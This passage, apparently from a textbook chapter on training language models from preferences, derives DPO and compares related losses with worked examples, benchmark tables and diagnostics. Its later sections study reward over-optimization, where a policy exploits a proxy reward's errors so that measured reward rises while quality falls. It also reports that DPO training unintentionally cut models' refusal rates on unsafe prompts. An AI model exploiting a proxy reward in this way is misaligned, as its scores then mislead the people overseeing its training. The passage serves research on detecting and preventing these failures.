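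| Outputs per prompt | Against one fixed output | Four opponents each | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 | 16 | 28 |
| 16 | 15 | 32 | 120 |
| 32 | 31 | 64 | 496 |
| 128 | 127 | 256 | 8,128 |

In *K2-Horizon*, a batch for knowledge-work training has 64 prompts with 32 outputs each. Comparing every pair of outputs for the same prompt would take 31,744 judgments per batch. Judging each pair in both orders, to remove position bias, would take 63,488, almost as many as Stiennon and colleagues collected from people for their entire project.

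Using fewer opponents reduces the number of comparisons but makes the measured share of wins noisier. For an output that should win half of its comparisons, the standard error of that share is 0.25 with four opponents and 0.09 with 31. Comparing every output with one fixed output takes even fewer comparisons, but the fixed output should be of middling quality, like the center of any star-shaped set of comparisons.

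## Training on stored pairs without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on stored pairs, without the two-stage method's repeated sampling or reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) derived it in *Direct Preference Optimization* by showing that the policy's own probabilities can replace the reward.

### Solving for the best policy

The derivation starts from the KL-penalized objective of the two-stage method. For one input it is

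$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\left[ r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

Assume for now that $\pi$ can be any probability distribution over outputs, not only one that a network can represent. Define a particular distribution

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

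The normalizing term $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking the logarithm of this definition and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Substituting this reward into the objective removes the reference model:

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

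$Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$.

Suppose the contract sentence has only two possible translations, "runs" and "expires". The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, their rewards are 0 and 0.1, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The unnormalized weights are 0.7 and $0.3e = 0.815$, so $Z$ is 1.515 and the best policy gives "expires" a probability of 0.54.

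With real outputs, nobody can compute $Z(x)$, because it is a sum over every possible output. Rafailov and colleagues use a method that doesn't require it.

### How the normalizing term cancels

The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between two rewards. Both outputs in a pair answer the same input, so both rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, and subtracting one from the other removes it:

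$$P(y_c \succ y_r) = \sigma\!\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)} \right)$$

Replacing the unknown $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, and choosing weights that make the observed judgments probable, gives the DPO loss:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)} \right)$$

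This is the reward model's loss from the two-stage method, with $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as the reward. In the contract example, this implicit reward is 0.058 for "expires" and −0.042 for "runs". Both are 0.042 below the true rewards, but the difference between the two words is still 0.1.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that any reward function can be written this way, up to a constant for each input, as long as the reference model gives every output some probability. Comparisons never determine that constant, so the substitution loses no generality. It also works for rankings, because $Z(x)$ cancels in the Plackett–Luce formula too.

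### What one training step does

For each pair, DPO uses the two outputs, the preference label, and each output's log-probability under both the policy and the reference model. The reference model is normally the supervised model that generated the outputs. If that model isn't available, Rafailov and colleagues first train a model to imitate the chosen outputs, then use it as both the reference model and the policy's starting point.

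Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, and the chosen output's log-probability is 2 higher under the policy than under the reference model, while the rejected output's is 1 lower. The scaled margin is $0.1 \times (2 - (-1)) = 0.3$. The policy predicts the label with a probability of $\sigma(0.3) = 0.574$, and the loss is $-\ln \sigma(0.3) = 0.554$. Before training, the policy and reference model are identical, so every pair starts with a margin of 0 and a loss of 0.693.

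With $\hat r$ for the implicit reward, the gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla L_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma\big(\hat r(y_r) - \hat r(y_c)\big)\, \big( \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x) \big)$$

The last bracket is the same difference of gradients that RLOO uses for two sampled outputs. The factor in front is $\beta$ times the probability that the policy assigns to the wrong verdict. In the example it is 0.1 × 0.426. With the ratios swapped, −1 for the chosen output and +2 for the rejected one, it would be 0.1 × 0.574. Pairs that the policy orders wrongly therefore change the policy more. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model's text degenerate. The formula for the gradient is correct in the body of their paper, but the appendix prints the weight the wrong way round.

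The value of $\beta$ determines how far the policy has to move to fit a given preference. If raters prefer one output 73.1% of the time, the scaled margin should be 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, the difference in log-ratios must be 10, which multiplies the odds of the chosen output against the rejected one by about 22,000. With $\beta = 0.5$, the difference only has to be 2, which multiplies the odds by about 7.4.

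### Single verdicts and the squared loss

Most stored pairs have only one verdict, so the data don't contain preference rates such as 73.1%. DPO treats each label as certain, and a larger margin always lowers its loss further. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that the loss is then lowest when the rejected output has a probability of zero, whatever the value of $\beta$. Even with three raters per pair, if 20% of people would prefer the other output, all three raters will pick the majority's choice about half the time.

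A reward model has the same weakness in theory, since the rewards that best fit its training data are also infinitely far apart. In practice, training stops well before the rewards reach that point, and their moderate values keep the policy near the reference model. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that DPO loses this protection by skipping the reward model. Stopping DPO early restores some of it, but then the length of training, rather than $\beta$, determines how far the policy moves from the reference model.

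Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), maximizes the probability of winning a comparison instead of a reward that can grow without limit. For stored pairs this leads to a squared loss:

$$L_{\text{IPO}} = \left( \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\tau} \right)^2$$

where $\tau$ is the strength of the drift penalty. With $\tau = 0.1$ the target is 5. The pair in the DPO example has a difference of 3 and an IPO loss of 4. A pair with a difference of 7 has the same loss, and the update pushes its two outputs back together.

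When a reference model gives two outputs a probability of 0.5 each and raters always prefer the first, the best IPO policy gives the first a probability of 0.993 at penalty strength $\tau = 0.1$, 0.622 at $\tau = 1$ and 0.512 at $\tau = 10$. DPO pushes that probability towards 1 in all three cases. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues confirmed the pattern by training small policies with three possible outputs, rather than language models, for 18,000 steps. One output had won both of its comparisons, and DPO gave it nearly all the probability at every penalty strength they tried.

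*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) rearranges the IPO loss to show that its target is a fixed distance from the reference model's preference. If the reference model's log-probability for the rejected output is 8 higher than for the chosen one, a trained policy that meets a target of 5 still favours the rejected output by 3. IPO also controls only the gap between the two outputs' log-probabilities. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that neither IPO nor DPO keeps each output's probability close to its value under the reference model.

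### A hinge in place of the logistic curve

SLiC-HF also stops pushing pairs apart, but by a simpler rule. It uses a hinge loss:

$$\max\big(0,\; \delta - \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)\big)$$

If $\delta$ is 1 and the chosen output's log-probability is 0.4 higher than the rejected one's, the hinge loss is 0.6. Once the gap reaches 1, the hinge loss is zero and the pair has no further effect. Unlike IPO, the hinge loss never shrinks a gap that is larger than $\delta$, and it computes the gap from the policy's log-probabilities alone, without a reference model. A second term raises the log-probability of a good output, as supervised training would, which stops the policy from drifting.

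*SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) showed that sequence likelihood calibration could learn from feedback collected on a different model's outputs. For summarizing Reddit posts, it was competitive with reinforcement learning with PPO and used less compute.

### Averaging over length

Sums of log-probabilities favour short outputs, because each additional token lowers the sum. Suppose the chosen output has 20 tokens and a log-probability of −20, and the rejected one has 10 tokens and a log-probability of −12. The rejected output has the higher sum, but the chosen one has the higher average per token, −1.0 compared with −1.2.

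SimPO uses the averages as its reward and drops the reference model:

$$L_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left( \frac{\beta}{|y_c|} \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_r|} \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x) - \gamma \right)$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens and $\gamma$ is a margin that the chosen output has to exceed. With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, the example has a scaled lead of 0.4, which the margin reduces to −0.6, so the loss is 1.04.

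In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) argue that this reward is closer to what the model does in use, when there is no reference model. After DPO training, the rejected output still had the higher average log-probability in about half of the training pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly. Removing the length average from SimPO cut the win rate of a Mistral model from 21.5% to 11.9%, and setting the margin $\gamma$ to zero cut it to 16.8%. With larger margins, the policy ranked more new pairs correctly, but beyond a certain point its responses got worse.

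Nothing in SimPO's loss limits how far the policy drifts from its starting point. Meng and colleagues found that a small learning rate and varied data kept it reasonably close, but they acknowledge that the policy could in principle reach a low loss while its text degenerates.

Dropping the reference model saves a modest amount of time and memory. In tests with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, SimPO, which has no reference model, took about 20% less time and used 10% less memory per GPU than a standard DPO implementation. With stored pairs, a developer using DPO can also compute the reference model's log-probabilities once before training and then remove the model from memory.

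### Adding a likelihood term

CPO (contrastive preference optimization) takes DPO and replaces the reference model with one that gives every output the same probability. The reference terms then cancel. Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, justify this with a proof that the simplified loss is, up to a constant, an upper bound on a DPO loss. But the reference model in that DPO loss is an ideal policy that already matches the chosen outputs, not the model from before preference training. The bound therefore doesn't show that the policy stays near its starting point. CPO relies for that on a likelihood term for the chosen output:

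$$L_{\text{CPO}} = -\log \sigma\big( \beta \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \beta \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x) \big) - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)$$

ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) also adds a likelihood term but compares odds instead of probabilities. It converts each output's average log-probability per token into a probability $p$, then computes the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Averages of −1.0 and −1.5 become probabilities of 0.368 and 0.223, and their log-odds differ by 0.71. ORPO can combine supervised and preference training in a single stage because one term trains the model to imitate the chosen output and the other trains it to favor that output over the rejected one. Meng and colleagues still got better results when they started ORPO from a supervised model.

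### What pairing adds

KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimization) needs no pairs. Each training example is one output with a label of "good" or "bad", such as a user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The method takes its name from the psychologists whose prospect theory says that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. For an output with log-ratio $u = \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, the loss is

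$$L_{\text{KTO}} = \begin{cases} \lambda_g\,\big(1 - \sigma(\beta u - z)\big) & \text{if the output is good} \\ \lambda_b\,\big(1 - \sigma(z - \beta u)\big) & \text{if the output is bad} \end{cases}$$

where $\lambda_g$ and $\lambda_b$ set the importance of each kind of example and $z$ is $\beta$ times the policy's KL divergence from the reference model. With $\beta = 0.1$, a divergence of 0.5 and both weights equal to 1, a good output with a log-ratio of +2 has a loss of $1 - \sigma(0.15) = 0.463$. A bad output with a log-ratio of −1 has the same loss. (The version of this formula in the SimPO paper has a plus sign in front of the second sigmoid where it should have a minus. Implemented as printed, it would make bad outputs more probable.)

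KTO's reference point does the job of the missing partner. In a pair, the unknown $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels exactly. A single output's implicit reward still contains it, so a value of 0.2 could be high for one prompt and low for another. Subtracting the KL divergence for the same prompt would solve this, because at the optimum

$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \mathrm{KL} = \frac{r(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi^*}[r(x,y')]}{\beta}$$

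This compares the output with the policy's average output for that prompt. However, Meng and colleagues give a reference point averaged over the whole data set, which corrects for the typical prompt but not for each one. Pairing two outputs for the same prompt corrects for each prompt automatically.

A thumbs-up has the advantage of showing that an output was acceptable, not merely better than another. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, nevertheless built much of their training data by splitting pairs and labelling each winner good and each loser bad. On such data, KTO matched or beat DPO for models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. It also matched DPO after they had removed up to 90% of the good examples. Services usually find single ratings easier to collect than comparisons, so KTO may be useful even where a model would learn more from each comparison. *MR-Align* (2025), for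 example, builds on KTO to make reasoning models more factual.

### The losses side by side

In the table, $\ell_c$ and $\ell_r$ are the policy's log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected outputs, $n_c$ and $n_r$ are the outputs' lengths in tokens, $u_c$ and $u_r$ are the log-ratios of the policy's probabilities to the reference model's, and $o_c$ and $o_r$ are ORPO's log-odds.

| Method | Loss for one example | Training data | Reference model |
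|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta u_c - \beta u_r)$ | Pairs | Yes |
| IPO | $(u_c - u_r - \frac{1}{2\tau})^2$ | Pairs | Yes |
| SLiC-HF | $\max(0,\, \delta - \ell_c + \ell_r) - \lambda \ell_c$ | Pairs | No |
| SimPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta \ell_c/n_c - \beta \ell_r/n_r - \gamma)$ | Pairs | No |
| CPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta \ell_c - \beta \ell_r) - \lambda \ell_c$ | Pairs | No |
| ORPO | $-\ell_c/n_c - \lambda\log\sigma(o_c - o_r)$ | Pairs | No |
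| KTO | $\lambda_g(1 - \sigma(\beta u - z))$ or $\lambda_b(1 - \sigma(z - \beta u))$ | Single outputs, good or bad | Yes |

The same symbol can need very different values in different rows. Meng and colleagues recommend a $\beta$ of 2 to 2.5 for SimPO, more than 20 times the value in the DPO example, because SimPO uses an average per token, which is much smaller than DPO's sum over the whole output.

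### A return to machine translation

In 2017, Kreutzer and colleagues found that pairwise training did little to improve neural translation. Xu and colleagues later developed CPO for the same task, starting from ALMA, a 13-billion-parameter translation model that further supervised training no longer improved much.

The researchers suspected that the reference translations were limiting ALMA, because a model that imitates references can't learn to translate better than they do. Two automatic quality models, which score a translation without a reference, rated ALMA's translations into English above the human references for 73% and 60% of sentences. For translations out of English, the figures were only 42% and 35%.

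For each source sentence, Xu and colleagues collected the human reference, a translation by GPT-4 and one by ALMA. The quality models scored all three. The researchers used the highest-scoring translation as the chosen output and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one, and left out the third. Even the rejected translation was often good, so the model learned to avoid small faults such as an omitted phrase. The dataset had 22,000 pairs, built from about 2,000 sentences for each of 10 translation directions and some human comparisons for two of those directions.

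CPO trained only 12 million added weights, 0.1% of the model's size. The resulting model, ALMA-R, matched or beat the strongest systems of the time, GPT-4 and the winners of the annual WMT translation competition, on test sets from 2021, 2022 and 2023. However, Xu and colleagues' headline evaluation averaged three automatic metrics, and two of them were the quality models that had labelled the training pairs. Some of the gain may therefore reflect how these two models score translations rather than which translations a reader would prefer.

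### The same models under two judges

Most papers that introduce a loss report that it beats DPO. *ORPO* (2024) reports that its method's win rate against DPO, as judged by a reward model, grew with model size. To compare losses more fairly, Meng and colleagues trained the same starting models on the same data with each loss and tuned the settings for each. GPT-4 Turbo judged the responses. In 2026, Pang and colleagues generated new responses with the models Meng's group had released and had GPT-4.1 judge them. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 in percent.

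| Loss | Llama 3 8B, GPT-4 Turbo | Llama 3 8B, GPT-4.1 | Mistral 7B, GPT-4 Turbo | Mistral 7B, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 6.2 | 3.7 | 8.4 | 2.4 |
| DPO | 18.2 | 9.4 | 15.1 | 5.1 |
| IPO | 14.4 | 5.9 | 11.8 | 5.5 |
| SLiC-HF | 12.3 | 5.2 | 10.9 | 4.4 |
| SimPO | 22.0 | 6.8 | 21.5 | 4.3 |
| CPO | 10.8 | 4.3 | 9.8 | 4.0 |
| ORPO | 12.2 | 5.4 | 14.7 | 4.4 |
| KTO | 14.2 | 4.3 | 13.1 | 5.0 |

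SimPO led clearly in 2024 but fell behind DPO on both models in 2026, although the policies had not changed. The benchmark has 805 questions, so a win rate of 5% has a standard error of about 0.8 points, and the differences in the last column are weak evidence for ranking the losses. But the drop from 21.5% to 4.3% is far too large to be due to chance. At least for these two models, SimPO's lead depended on the judge.

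SimPO did better in other tests. On the Arena-Hard benchmark with GPT-4.1 as the judge, it beat DPO by 4.5 points for Mistral and 1.3 points for Llama. It also kept its lead when training started from Meta's finished chat version of Llama 3, with 24.7% against 19.5% under the new judge and 44.7% against 40.3% under the old one.

DPO came first or second in every column of the table, and no variant beat it consistently. KTO scored below DPO in all four of Meng and colleagues' setups, contrary to the results KTO's developers reported. A team choosing a loss can reasonably start with a well-tuned DPO run and test SimPO against it, using more than one judge.

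Differences between losses may also depend on model size. Ethayarajh and colleagues compared DPO with an early version of SLiC and two other methods on seven models with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters. In models with up to 7 billion parameters, preference training added almost nothing to supervised training. DPO's advantage over SLiC was significant only at 13 billion parameters and above.

### Direct losses against reinforcement learning

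With unlimited data, DPO and the two-stage method would reach the same policy. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that this holds even when the preferences do not fit the Bradley–Terry formula, as long as the best-fitting rewards are finite. Any difference between the two methods must then come from limited data or imperfect optimization.

The original experiments favoured DPO. Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2 to continue film reviews positively, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. Over 22 training runs with different methods and settings, DPO earned more reward than PPO at every distance from the reference model, even when PPO had access to the true reward. They also trained a 6-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared each system's summaries with human-written ones, and preferred DPO's about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%. People comparing the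 two systems directly chose DPO's summary 58% of the time. When both policies summarized news articles without further training, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the human-written summaries and PPO won 26%.

PPO has many settings, and a weak implementation can make any rival look good. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained a PPO policy of similar size whose Reddit summaries beat human-written ones about 70% of the time before correction for length. Their judges were people, not GPT-4, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that the PPO baseline could have been stronger. For dialogue, Rafailov and colleagues tested a publicly available PPO model, which never did better than a smaller base model with 2.8 billion parameters and no preference training. They therefore compared DPO with using a reward model to pick the best of 128 responses, and DPO did about as well.

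To separate the effect of the learned reward from the rest of PPO, Ethayarajh and colleagues applied PPO's clipped update to stored pairs, with a fixed reward of +1 for every chosen output and −1 for every rejected one. This method was sensitive to its settings, but it did as well as DPO on every model except the largest, with 30 billion parameters, where it did much worse. A learned reward is apparently not essential for learning from stored pairs at moderate model sizes. The experiment doesn't test what a reward model adds when it scores new outputs, which is its main use in reinforcement learning.

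### Outputs that no stored pair covers

A direct loss compares the policy with the reference model only on the outputs in the data. Suppose an input has three possible outputs, A, B and C, and the stored pairs only compare A with B. If the loss is lowest when A is twice as probable as B, then probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 for A, B and C minimize it, but so do 0.02, 0.01 and 0.97. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give a similar example to show that the solution is not unique unless the data cover everything the reference model can produce.

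In reinforcement learning, a policy with the second set of probabilities would sample C almost every time. The reward model would score C, and the drift penalty would apply if C was improbable under the reference model. DPO doesn't sample outputs during training, so it has no such check. Without that check, the chosen output's probability can also fall during training, as long as the rejected output's probability falls faster.

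### Sampling and labelling again

Developers can restore the check by running a direct loss in rounds.

1. Sample two or more outputs for each prompt from the current policy.
2. Have people, a judge or a reward model label them.
3. Train on the new pairs with DPO or another direct loss.
4. Repeat with the updated policy.

People can rarely label fast enough for many rounds, so the second step usually uses a reward model or judge, which DPO was meant to avoid. Meng and colleagues ran a single round, sampling five responses per prompt from the starting model and using a small ranking model to pair the best with the worst. Replacing the ranking model with a stronger reward model improved the results significantly.

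The choice of reference model changes what the rounds add up to. If every round keeps the original reference model, new pairs improve the estimate of the same best policy. If each round instead uses the latest policy as the reference model, the penalties no longer hold the policy near its original starting point. With the same reward in every round, the best policy after $k$ rounds is

$$\pi_k(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{k\, r(x,y)/\beta}$$

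which is what a single round with $\beta/k$ would give. In the contract example, the probability of "expires" goes from 0.30 to 0.54 after one round, 0.76 after two and 0.90 after three. A team that resets the reference model should therefore count the rounds as part of its penalty setting.

For IPO, new samples can even change which output is best. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) writes its best policy as

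$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{P(y \succ \mu)/\tau}$$

where $P(y \succ \mu)$ is the probability that $y$ beats an output drawn from the sampling distribution $\mu$. Suppose that A beats B 40% of the time and C 95% of the time, while B beats C 60% of the time. The table shows how often A and B win under two sampling distributions, counting a meeting of two identical outputs as half a win.

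| Share of A, B and C among the samples | A wins | B wins |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, 10%, 80% | 85% | 59% |
| 45%, 45%, 10% | 50% | 55.5% |

With $\tau = 0.1$ and a reference model that gives A and B equal probability, the first distribution makes A about 13 times as probable as B, while the second makes B 1.7 times as probable as A. An early policy that often writes C would learn to favor A, and later rounds would reverse this. That can't happen if preferences fit the Bradley–Terry formula, because whichever of A and B beats C more often must then also beat the other more often than not.

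*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) uses the same dependence on sampling to analyse what happens when a deployed model's outputs become its next training data. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) reports that IPO becomes equivalent to Nash-MD in the limit of continuous resampling. Nash-MD treats training as a game between policies and looks for a policy that no other beats more than half the time, after accounting for the drift penalty.

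Among recent open models, Olmo 3 and Instella-MoE include DPO on stored pairs, while Kimi K2 has no such stage and makes its comparisons during reinforcement learning.

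## Diagnosing preference training that goes wrong

A falling DPO loss means that the margin between chosen and rejected outputs is growing on the stored pairs, but the chosen outputs may not have become more probable, and the policy may not be writing better text. To check, a team has to log the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected outputs separately, save checkpoints during training, and sample outputs from each checkpoint.

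### The chosen output becomes less probable

In the earlier DPO example, log-ratios of +2 and −1 gave a scaled margin of 0.3 at $\beta = 0.1$. Log-ratios of −3 and −6 give the same margin, since $0.1 \times (-3 - (-6)) = 0.3$, and therefore the same loss. But the chosen output has 5% of the probability it had under the reference model, and the rejected one has 0.25%.

During preference training, the average log-probability of the chosen outputs can fall even as the loss falls, which *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls likelihood displacement. The lost probability goes to other outputs, which is benign if they are as good as the chosen one and catastrophic if they are much worse or mean the opposite.

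To see where the probability goes, the researchers trained models on a single prompt that asked whether the model agreed with a statement, using one-token answers. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 and raised the probability of "Yes", among other tokens. Training Llama 3 8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" lowered the probability of "Sure" from 0.98 to 0.39 and raised the probabilities of "Maybe", "No" and "Never". Training a model to prefer "Yes" to "No" also lowered the probability of "Yes", but most of that probability went to harmless variants such as "yes".

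The cause is how the network computes its logits. Each token has a vector, and its logit is the inner product of that vector with the network's hidden state. A DPO step moves the hidden state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. If the two vectors are similar, most of their shared component cancels, and the remaining direction can point away from both.

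Suppose "No" has the vector (1, 0.2), "Never" has (1.5, 0) and "Yes" has (−1, 0), so the first coordinate stands for negation. Subtracting the vector for "Never" from the vector for "No" gives (−0.5, 0.2). Moving the hidden state by that amount has the following effect.

| Token | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | −0.46 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Never (rejected) | −0.75 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
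| Yes | +0.50 | 0.10 | 0.23 |

"No" has gained on "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" has gained on both.

For longer outputs, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of similarity called the CHES score (centered hidden embedding similarity). If $H_c$ and $H_r$ are the sums of the hidden states over the chosen and rejected outputs, then

$$\mathrm{CHES} = H_c \cdot H_r - \lVert H_c \rVert^2$$

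Computing the CHES score takes one pass through the data before training. The researchers trained models on sets of 512 pairs, grouped by CHES score. The chosen outputs lost more probability as the scores rose, and gained probability in the set with the lowest scores. The number of edits separating the two texts in a pair did not predict this loss.

In a safety experiment, displacement made models less likely to refuse unsafe prompts. Razin and colleagues sampled two responses to each prompt and trained the models to prefer refusals. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so a reward model picked the better one. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B.

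Adding a likelihood term for the chosen output, as CPO does, prevented the drop. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores raised refusal rates further. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs also worked, but the drop returned when more were kept. Filtering therefore discards most of the data, while imitating the chosen outputs of close pairs, as Pang and colleagues did, wastes less of it.

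The log-probability of chosen outputs can fall even while the model is improving. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, point out that the reference model has usually been trained on the chosen outputs. The average log-ratio of those outputs is then roughly minus the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model, so it must fall as the policy moves away from the reference model. In their experiments, win rates at first improved as the chosen outputs lost probability, and got worse only later. In *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), the log-probability of the chosen output rose slowly before it declined, so a check early in training can miss the decline.

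Reading what the policy now writes helps show where the lost probability went. Some of it may have gone to paraphrases. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that one training step also raised the probability of lightly edited versions of the chosen output.

Researchers have not settled on a standard fix. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) changes the measure of drift used to derive DPO. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) looks for small weight changes that make the chosen output more probable and the rejected one less probable.

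### The proxy reward rises while quality falls

A reward model can be accurate on ordinary outputs and wrong about the unusual ones that a policy finds by optimizing against it. The reward then keeps rising after quality has begun to fall, which is called over-optimization. Measuring it takes many quality judgments at every stage of training, and most projects can't afford to collect that many from people.

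*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced human labelers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the truth.

1. The true reward model labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, always choosing the one with the higher score.
2. Smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from those labels.
3. The researchers optimized a policy against each proxy, either with PPO or by best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ outputs and keeps the one the proxy scores highest.
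4. The true reward model scored the results.

Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gain in true reward followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the method and the proxy. Best-of-$n$ peaks at $d = a/2b$. If $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$, the peak comes at $d = 2.5$, with a gain of 1.25. Best-of-$n$ has a divergence of $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, so this corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 outputs. For reinforcement learning the peak is at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. Gao and colleagues fitted the first curve with $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

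Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall in quality alone. If the true reward has a variance of 1 and the proxy adds normally distributed noise with a variance of 0.5, outputs that the proxy scores 3 above the mean have an expected true reward 2 above the mean. The true gain is smaller than the proxy's estimate, but it is still a gain. For quality to fall, the proxy must be systematically wrong about the outputs that the policy moves towards.

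Larger proxies and more comparisons both raised the peak true reward. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies hardly did better than chance, and training on the same comparisons four times didn't help. The drift penalty stopped the policy earlier on the same curve but didn't increase true reward at a given divergence, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. Reinforcement learning also reached the same true reward at a much higher divergence than best-of-$n$, so a safe divergence limit for one method doesn't apply to the other.

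Direct losses also over-optimize, even though they have no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarize Reddit posts with DPO, IPO and SLiC, using seven penalty strengths for each. Win rates judged by GPT-4 rose and then fell as the policies moved away from the reference model. With weak penalties, the best checkpoint often came only a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. IPO over-optimized less, and the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, over-optimized most. The formula that describes over-optimization in reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates well.

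The researchers trace the problem to outputs that don't appear in any of the preference pairs. In a small artificial task with one preference pair, training with any of the three losses moved probability onto sequences that were not in the data.

A study from September 2026 connects the safe amount of optimization to the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, assume that the true rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation $s$. They prove that $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$ can raise the average true reward by no more than

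$$s\,\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\; \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. The logarithm appears because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the expected maximum of $N$ normal draws grows only like $\sqrt{2 \ln N}$. If $p$ is 0.001, 100,000 comparisons support a divergence of about 5.3 and a gain of at most $3.3s$. A million comparisons support a divergence of 7.6 and a gain of at most $3.9s$.

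In this model, a comparison gives no information about any third response, whereas a real reward model generalizes. The experimental results nevertheless matched the predicted pattern. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the true rewards, and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, compared with 57.1% for $M$. However, $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, so the data establish that returns diminish steeply but provide little evidence for the square root specifically. Aouad and colleagues also used best-of-$n$ and reweighted sampled responses instead of training a policy, and they used no human labels.

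A real project has no true reward to plot. The nearest substitute is to have people, or a judge not used in training, compare outputs from several checkpoints with those from a fixed baseline, and to keep the checkpoint with the highest win rate. AlpacaFarm found the same rise and fall with human labels and human judges, so the pattern does not depend on simulated rewards.

### Outputs get longer

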